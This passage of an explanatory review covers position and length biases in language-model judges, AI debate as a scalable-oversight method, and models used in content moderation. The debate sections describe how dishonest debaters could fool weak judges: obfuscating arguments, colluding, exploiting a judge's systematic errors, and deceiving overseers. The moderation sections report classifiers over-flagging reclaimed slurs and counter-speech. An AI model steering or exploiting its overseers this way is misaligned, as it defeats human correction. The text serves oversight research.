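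Some of those changes are ordinary inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the facts with no arguments from either side, it gave its most common verdict 92% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 11% of its verdicts, so order may have had no effect on it. The evidence of an order effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 18% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, although two of its runs without arguments would disagree only 3% to 6% of the time. Repeating each trial with the arguments in the same order would have been a better control, because competing arguments may make a judge less consistent.

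A model's average preference for one position can be misleading. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 58% of trials, but the first party won 51% of the time, so its preferences for the first and second positions almost cancelled out. Seven of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant preference, two for the first party and five for the second.

### Whether reasoning helps

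Evidence is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to order. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a thinking mode raised average consistency across several biases, including position, from 83–91% to 91–94%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models also used evidence more evenly regardless of where it appeared among several documents.

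Other results suggest the opposite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme order effects when judges compared two answers without reasoning first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested economic choices, found that reasoning greatly increased position bias in three small models and reversed its direction in a fourth.

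Suttle and Lillis tested ten pairs of set-ups that differed mainly in how much the judge reasoned. The table shows the percentage of trials in which reversing the order changed the winner.

| Judge | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 16 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
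| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 35 | 38 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58 | 31 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5-nano a great deal but made seven of the other judges slightly worse. The reported proportions imply only about 116 trials per set-up, so most of the differences are too small to mean much. The results may be mixed because reasoning helps when the judge can work out the answer. In a case that divided appeal judges, it may just produce a better justification for whichever side the model already favours.

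### Speaking second in a debate

Swapping the order of submissions is harder when the parties answer each other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two debate formats. In simultaneous debates, both debaters write each round's arguments without seeing the other's, so the researchers could put them in either order. In sequential debates, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying, so swapping the two would make the exchange incoherent.

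Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns speaking first, so the second speaker would win about half of them if order made no difference. The second speaker won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings, even though the prompt told the judge to think step by step.

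The second speaker gets an extra chance to rebut, and the first can't answer the second's final argument, so the effect isn't pure position bias. The questions also had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the judge became less accurate.

How the debaters got their sides may also explain part of the result. The opening speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose values conflicted with the speaker's own earlier answers, and it often chose the side that such a judge would like. This often left the second speaker with the side the opener had originally preferred. The actual judge had no assigned values, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may simply have agreed with that side. On average, it picked the same side in 86% of the sequential debates on a given question. Carro and colleagues say their rotation rules out effects of who defended which side, but changing the opener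 doesn't solve this problem if the opener always chooses.

There is some evidence of order effects in debates that have right answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the correct debater spoke first, and Qwen-2.5-7B's depended on it less. A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used only simultaneous debates and swapped the arguments. A shop could do much the same by collecting a statement from each party, exchanging the statements, and allowing each party one reply by the same deadline.

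### Inconsistent rankings

The order of comparisons can also matter when a judge compares more than two parties. Suppose a neighbour says that the courier handed them the parcel and that the customer later collected it. To find the most credible account, the shop has its model compare two at a time. The model rates the customer's account above the courier's, the courier's above the neighbour's, and the neighbour's above the customer's. If the shop starts with the customer and the courier, the customer wins and then loses to the neighbour. If it starts with the courier and the neighbour, the courier wins and then loses to the customer. Whichever party is left out of the first comparison wins overall. A swap test wouldn't reveal this, because each of the three verdicts could be the same whichever account is presented first.

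Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Small 3.1 produce cycles when comparing summaries, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used 30 documents with eight summaries each, which gives 56 possible groups of three per document. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups formed a cycle on average, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one. That share reached 67% when Llama judged fluency.

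The share of documents with cycles overstates the problem, because a document counts if even one of its 56 groups forms a cycle. On coherence, Llama never produced more than two cycles per document. Mistral had a more serious problem that is not visible in its average. On average, 4.1% of its groups formed cycles, but on its worst document 30.4% did, which is more than the 25% expected from coin flips and means its preferences on that document were useless as a ranking.

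Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't reliably bring them closer to human rankings. They suggest using cycles to find cases that need human review. All four judges are small or old, but newer models may still have the problem, since Feng and colleagues found cycles as well as order effects in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Length

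A longer submission may deserve to win because it contains more evidence. A courier who sends a delivery log, a clear photograph and a GPS trace should usually beat a customer who writes one line. *Length bias* is a preference for extra words that add nothing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work from 2023 in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, and reward models gave longer replies higher scores even when the extra text didn't help.

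*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content with two sets of answer pairs, one in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter without adding facts and one in which it is more complete. All three judges reported favoured the padded answers in the first set, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. In the second set, they picked the more complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they recognised useful content but also gave some credit for padding.

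Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (all below 0.011). This doesn't contradict the padding result, because they compared existing answers that differed in content as well as length. If the longer answers were usually better, a correlation near zero could mean that the judges were penalizing length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models do this. An older model preferred long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, sometimes chose short wrong answers over longer correct ones.

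The direction of the effect also varies in legal disputes. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the side that made more arguments won 59% of the cases judged by Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but only 43% of those judged by Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 set-ups. However, the argument counts are unreliable. A model produced them, and two research assistants who counted the arguments in 50 submissions agreed on the number in only one.

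*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that expanding one agent's wrong argument from a sentence to three paragraphs made the deciding model less accurate on most tasks. The longer versions may also have added new reasons, so length alone may not explain the drop.

A strict word limit would prevent padding, but it could force the party with more evidence to leave some out. The shop could instead limit only the written argument and let each party attach as many documents as it needs. It could test its judge for length bias by adding sentences that contain no new information to the courier's account and checking that the verdict stays the same.

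## Judging debates between AI systems

A model judging a dispute between a customer and a courier can understand what they tell it, even if they hide things. When the parties are AI systems, the judge may be unable to follow their reasoning. Researchers deliberately create such disputes in *debate*, where a person or a weaker model decides which of two arguing models has the correct answer. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

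Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a method of oversight in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, honest debaters would tend to win, and developers could use the verdicts as rewards to train honest models.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Suppose a courier company bills a shop £9,300 for 1,024 deliveries, and the judge has time to check only one of them. The company's model defends the bill and the shop's model attacks it. The company's model gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two must add up to £9,300. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the shop's model picks that half. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one delivery is left, which the judge checks against the price list. The judge will always reject a false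 bill if the shop's model can add up, and always accept a true one if the company's model can.

Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems are far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

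Real debates can fall short of this ideal when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. In the billing example, this would happen if neither model could tell which half of the list contained the mistake. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate designed to avoid it. Debates can also fall short because some questions may not break into steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives the case of truths that one can know only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. For instance, a clerk who has read thousands of refund claims may recognise a false one without being able to argue why it is false.

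*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a stronger debater might win while defending the weaker side, and that a losing debater might deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more random. It adds that debaters might cooperate in ways that make the outcome less accurate, unless one side's gain is always the other's loss.

A correct rebuttal helps only if the judge recognises it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reviews 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The errors in the 12 debates about common misconceptions had more varied causes. Six of these debates involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour.

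### The difference that hidden evidence makes

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the question and what the debaters chose to show. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found the same for debates between language models, and also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

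Consultancy is weak in this setting because when a consultant shows no evidence against its answer, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In the 2023 experiment, 52% of the mistakes in consultancy involved key evidence that the judge had failed to get out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. Debate had problems too. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater could have made better use of the story, and in a quarter of them the judge had ended the debate after one round.

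Debate helped much less when the judge could see all the evidence. The 2024 study of weak judges extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. In these tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

In the parcel case, if only the debaters can open the driver's GPS log, the judge will learn a new fact when the customer's model quotes the line that the courier's model left out. If the judge already has the log, the customer's model can help only by explaining what the log means. The supervisor of a more capable system also needs explanations, since they may have all the files and still not understand them.

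### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A copy of that model, the critic, read the solution and chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual form of consultancy, in which the consultant is often told to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

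The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each class of solution, correct or incorrect,

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + f}$$

where $h$ is the number of solutions in the class that the judge labels properly, $m$ the number it misses and $f$ the number it wrongly puts in the class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its $F_1$ is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

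The table shows how often each model could solve the problems by itself, and how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

| Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Task | Change in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | +14.0 |
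| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The third depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt improved the judge's results in consultancy and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is valuable if the verdicts will be used as rewards, since approving a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning in the model being trained.

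Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The debaters must be better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true in all five pairings. The critic must also be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and in the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better.

The judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had done their own working before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judges nearly always had. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own working in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it did so in only 16% to 31%. It tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as testimony, although it could have tested it.

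Five pairings are too few to establish this explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. Ranking the pairings by an irrelevant trait would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten, and the researchers looked at more than one possible predictor. The same two pairings failed to meet both conditions, so the data can't show whether meeting one would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

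This result has another limitation as evidence for oversight. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels from the critic alone. A judge is meant to catch a critic that misleads, but these critics had no reason to mislead because they could take whichever side they believed.

Rebuttals added little in the successful pairings, where judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For a single verdict, it seems sensible to have one model propose an answer, another check it once, and the judge read both. A shop could try this on old refund claims with known outcomes, after confirming that the critic is more accurate than the judge on those claims. Rebuttals might still matter against a dishonest critic, or when the debate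 is used for training.

### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the same kind of debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

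The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though people became more confident.

This is encouraging, but less so than it first looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 people out of 92, and with a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the general topic. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so guessing couldn't have improved its score. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could also be due to chance.

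Confidence ratings suggest that some people learned from the debates. Of all the participants who judged a debate on the same question, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right. Of the about one quarter who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, though a few of them may have already known the answer.

The models had much less to learn, since most of them probably knew the facts from training. To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which they prompted half of the judges to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

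| Judge | No assigned belief (%) | Assigned beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Debate removed 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 28% of human errors. GPT-5.2 gained fewer points than people did (5.6 against 16.3) because it started with far fewer errors. The paper's title, which says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not, is therefore too simple for at least GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by similar amounts after debate and after consultancy, but only the drop after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) was significant. Claude Sonnet 4 may be easy to talk out of a right answer. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading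 debates.

When judges were assigned beliefs, all of them had room to improve, but only two improved significantly. This is weaker evidence of poor judging than it seems, because the prompt told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 judges assigned a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, which looks more like commitment to a role than a failure to understand the debate.

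Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. GPT-5.2 would fall in the useful range, Claude Sonnet 4 would be too close to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models would be too far below it. Human judges don't fit this account easily, since they benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest. The study also didn't vary the gap directly. All of the model judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether debate would help a current model, as it did GPT-5.2, or hurt it, as it did Claude Sonnet 4.

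### Panels of judges

If one judge is right with probability $p$ and three judges err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p)$$

If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right 61% of the time. Carro and colleagues found gains of about this size for people. After the debate, accuracy was 62.5% when they combined individual verdicts by majority vote and 65.3% when they gave confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the case did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

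Model judges gain less from voting because, as Li and colleagues found, their errors overlap. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, uses a formula for how much the error of a vote varies. With $K$ judges, an individual error rate $\varepsilon$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\rho\right]$$

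Seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to $7/(1 + 6 \times 0.5)$, or 1.75, independent judges. In the study, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When the judges debated one another, the group never did better than its strongest member.

The model panels in the study by Carro and colleagues seem to do even worse, largely because of the study's design. For each debate, the researchers built one panel in which most judges were assigned the true belief and another in which most were assigned the false one. If judges always kept their assigned beliefs, majority voting would therefore score exactly 50%, whatever the panel size. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.8%. This shows that the debates rarely changed the assigned beliefs, but it is weak evidence about panels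 whose members start with their own opinions.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss the case and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

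A shop that wants several opinions on a refund should probably have different models vote separately and involve a person if the vote is split.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debate forces both sides to keep arguing even after one sees that it is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them concede in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two expert models first answered graduate-level questions separately, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. In each of up to five turns, the experts identified the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

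The table compares this with debate and with two consultants who argued separately. The last row, which comes from the experts' own scores, shows what a judge would get by always siding with the stronger expert.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
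| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always siding with the stronger expert | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, which left the judges no more accurate than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. But the judge contributed almost nothing, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how often two models reach the correct answer through discussion. On average, it is also slightly worse than always trusting the stronger expert, although a judge might not know which expert that is.

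This explains why the method helped weak judges, who do better if the experts settle their disagreement first, but not stronger judges, who can learn something from the disagreement. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but fell short by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the more capable ones.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", where both settle on a wrong answer. That risk may be acceptable when competent models answer ordinary questions. It is more serious when the models might deceive their overseers, because debate was attractive for giving each model an opponent with a reason to object, and this approach removes that reason.

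### Arguing well and being right

A judge needs to be told whether to decide which side argued better or which side is right, because the answers can differ. In a delivery dispute, for example, the courier's model might submit a fluent account of the company's delivery procedures, while the customer's model writes only, "The door in the photograph is green and ours is red." The courier's model would have argued better by most standards, but the customer would be right.

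There is decent evidence that models can assess the quality of arguments. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

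The model judges gave lower scores than people did, however, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. So even when a model ranks speeches well, applying a fixed pass mark to its scores may fail speeches that people accept. The best model judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by the human experts.

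These results don't measure whether a judge can find the truth, because most of the topics were policy questions with no established correct answer, and speeches for and against a ban can be equally good. A model could score perfectly on this test and still side with the more eloquent party in every factual dispute.

In debates with a known answer, the useful measure is how often the side defending that answer wins. Persuasiveness improves this rate only if it helps that side more than the other. In the 2024 experiment where judges couldn't read the stories being debated, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, probably because an honest debater could find real quotations to support its answer. A prompt can help by asking the judge which answer is correct and what evidence supports it, and by telling it not to score the debaters' performance. But a judge that can't check the evidence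 may still judge by performance.

People respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers added rhetoric aimed at common biases to one side's argument, sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the one accusing an innocent suspect. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used the rhetoric, whether or not that side was right. The uncertainty is considerable (2.9 to 14.2 points), and no single type of rhetoric had a significant effect by itself.

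The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had swayed none in the opposite direction, so the result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. This selection is reasonable for testing adversarial debaters, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works. The researchers never tested debates in which both sides used the same rhetoric. If the rhetoric helps true and false claims equally, its effects might cancel out in those debates.

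### Errors that a debater can exploit

A judge can be accurate on average and still perform badly against a debater that looks for its weaknesses. Suppose the judge in the billing dispute always misreads the price for one postcode, which covers 2% of deliveries, and judges the other 98% correctly. The company's model can put its whole overcharge into a delivery to that postcode. Even if the shop's model traces the overcharge to that delivery, the judge will misread the price and approve the false bill. If the judge made random mistakes on 2% of deliveries, the same trick would fail 98% of the time.

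According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a judge needs to be reliable on every claim an adversary could steer the debate towards. The debates between Claude Opus 4.5 and its copy don't test this, because the debaters defended statements that the researchers had chosen and nobody had trained them to find the judges' weak points.

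*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* distinguishes a judge's random errors, which should average out over many verdicts during training, from its systematic errors, which should not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate can make a judge harder to exploit during training, but only after they limited the length of the critic's arguments.

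Voudouris and colleagues suggest that varied panels might help, since different judges may misread different postcodes. This would work only if the judges' errors differ, and *SLMJury* found that the best small judges shared most of their errors. The safety case sketch proposes letting debaters block types of claim on which judges tend to be wrong. In the billing dispute, the shop's model could then block claims that depend on the misread postcode, but it would first have to identify the misreading. The sketch also leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable. A judge's score on ordinary test cases can't determine that limit, because a debater chooses which cases the judge has to decide.

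## Content moderation reports and appeals

Content moderation usually involves a dispute once somebody reports a post, although it can look like classifying posts under labels such as "hate speech". The reporter says another user broke a written rule, the accused user may deny it, and the loser may appeal.

Suppose a user of a football forum reports a reply that reads, "We don't want your kind here." The moderator may have to make four decisions, in this order:

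| Decision | What the reply shows | What the moderator may need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did it break a rule? | A hostile phrase | Whether "your kind" means an ethnic group or fans of a rival club |
| Who broke the rule? | The account that posted it | Whether the user was quoting somebody else's insult to object to it |
| Who provoked whom? | Nothing | The earlier messages, including any the reporter has deleted |
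| What sanction fits? | How hostile the words are | Earlier warnings, and the usual penalty for similar posts |

Moderators don't always need context for the first decision. They can enforce a ban on external links from the post alone, but to enforce a ban on trolling they have to work out what the user intended.

The reporter also has an advantage because they choose which message the moderator reads first. A form that labels the reporter "Me" could increase this advantage, since some models were less willing to blame Wikipedia editors who were labeled that way. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) applies legal theory to the design of reporting systems. The judge investigates in an inquisitorial system, while the parties present their cases in an adversarial one. Many platforms do little investigating and hear little from the parties before they act, and the accused user may learn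 of the report only when they are sanctioned.

### Applying a community's rules

Early work such as *LLM-Mod* (Kolla and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models could help moderators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined cases on which moderators themselves disagree. Its dataset contains 4.3 million approvals and removals, logged over five years in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. Two moderators took opposite actions in about one case in seven. Disputed cases more often involved trolling or brigading, in which users of one community descend on another, while undisputed cases more often involved formatting or spam.

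Many of the disputes began with simple bots that remove comments containing listed words. One bot removed a joke about body fat because its author used the word "europoor", which was on a racism list. By one of the paper's counts, 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, who nearly always restored what the bot had removed. By another count, bots were involved in only 46% of disputed actions, so their exact share is unclear.

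Alipour and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a community's description and rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They scored the answers against the moderators' last action. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 where human moderators had agreed, 0.59 where a bot had been involved in the dispute, and 0.51 where the dispute was between people. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the best model was barely better than guessing on disputes between people, where moderators might most want a second opinion.

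But the models never saw the conversation around the comment. Almost 40% of the comments in the full log were included because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so some removals may have had nothing to do with the comment's wording. A person shown only the comment might have done no better. The low scores are good evidence against judging reported comments in isolation, but weaker evidence about how well the same models could do with the full thread.

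*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) includes results on PluRule, a set of Reddit comments for which a model must name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. A system called Jev-compact scored 58.2% when it could choose only among rules that moderators had applied in similar past cases. It named the right rule for 28.7% of the violating comments and cleared 87.6% of the compliant ones. When it could choose among all the rules, it found more violations (43.9%) but cleared only 63.2% of the compliant comments.

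Half of the comments in that test broke a rule, so false removals might be more common in practice than in the test. In a queue of 1,000 comments where 100 break a rule, the more cautious version of Jev-compact would identify about 29 violations and wrongly flag about 112 compliant comments. The other version would identify 44 and wrongly flag 331. Either might be useful for drawing a moderator's attention to a comment, but neither should remove comments by itself.

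Better rules would help only partly. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that putting a policy in a prompt can't fully determine how a model applies it. For example, a model given a rule against trolling must still decide what counts as trolling in a community where regulars insult one another affectionately.

### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and counter-speech

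These errors affect some users more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "Blacks", "Jews" or "Gays". As a result, they flagged too much dialect, counter-speech, reclaimed language and neutral description, and missed hateful posts that used coded language. In the football example, such a service might flag a user who repeats the insult to condemn it, and miss "your kind" when it refers to an ethnic group.

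Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether four general models and four moderation systems could distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs, in which members of the targeted group express pride or affection, from derogatory uses. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. Overall kappa with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04.

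About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so labeling every use "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. This is partly a problem with the test, because WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

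The definitions made GPT-4o more accurate but Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, with its F1 score for reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a uniform drop in the probability it assigned to a violation, with no better separation between reclaimed and derogatory uses. But in their figures the average drop was 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which suggests that the separation did improve somewhat.

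The models that could write explanations were also asked to identify the context of each slur, such as quotation, sarcasm or counter-speech. Definitions helped most of them overall but made them worse on the b-word, and WildChat used only three of the eight categories. All of these models are small or old, so the results may not apply to current ones. Missing context would still be a problem for a better model, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't confirm. The title of the study behind the data, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), also refers to communities' "heterogeneous attitudes" to reclaimed language, so a majority label hides disagreement.

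### Where platforms use language models

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company switches to AI-first enforcement only after a system has consistently outperformed the existing ones, and people still make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

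Outside accounts are less favourable. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal mistaken bans only through more AI. That could be consistent with Meta's statement if few appeals reach a final decision by a person. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relayed complaints that Meta employees had made to the Guardian about wrongful removals and poor handling of nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. These relative figures don't measure how many posts the systems wrongly remove.

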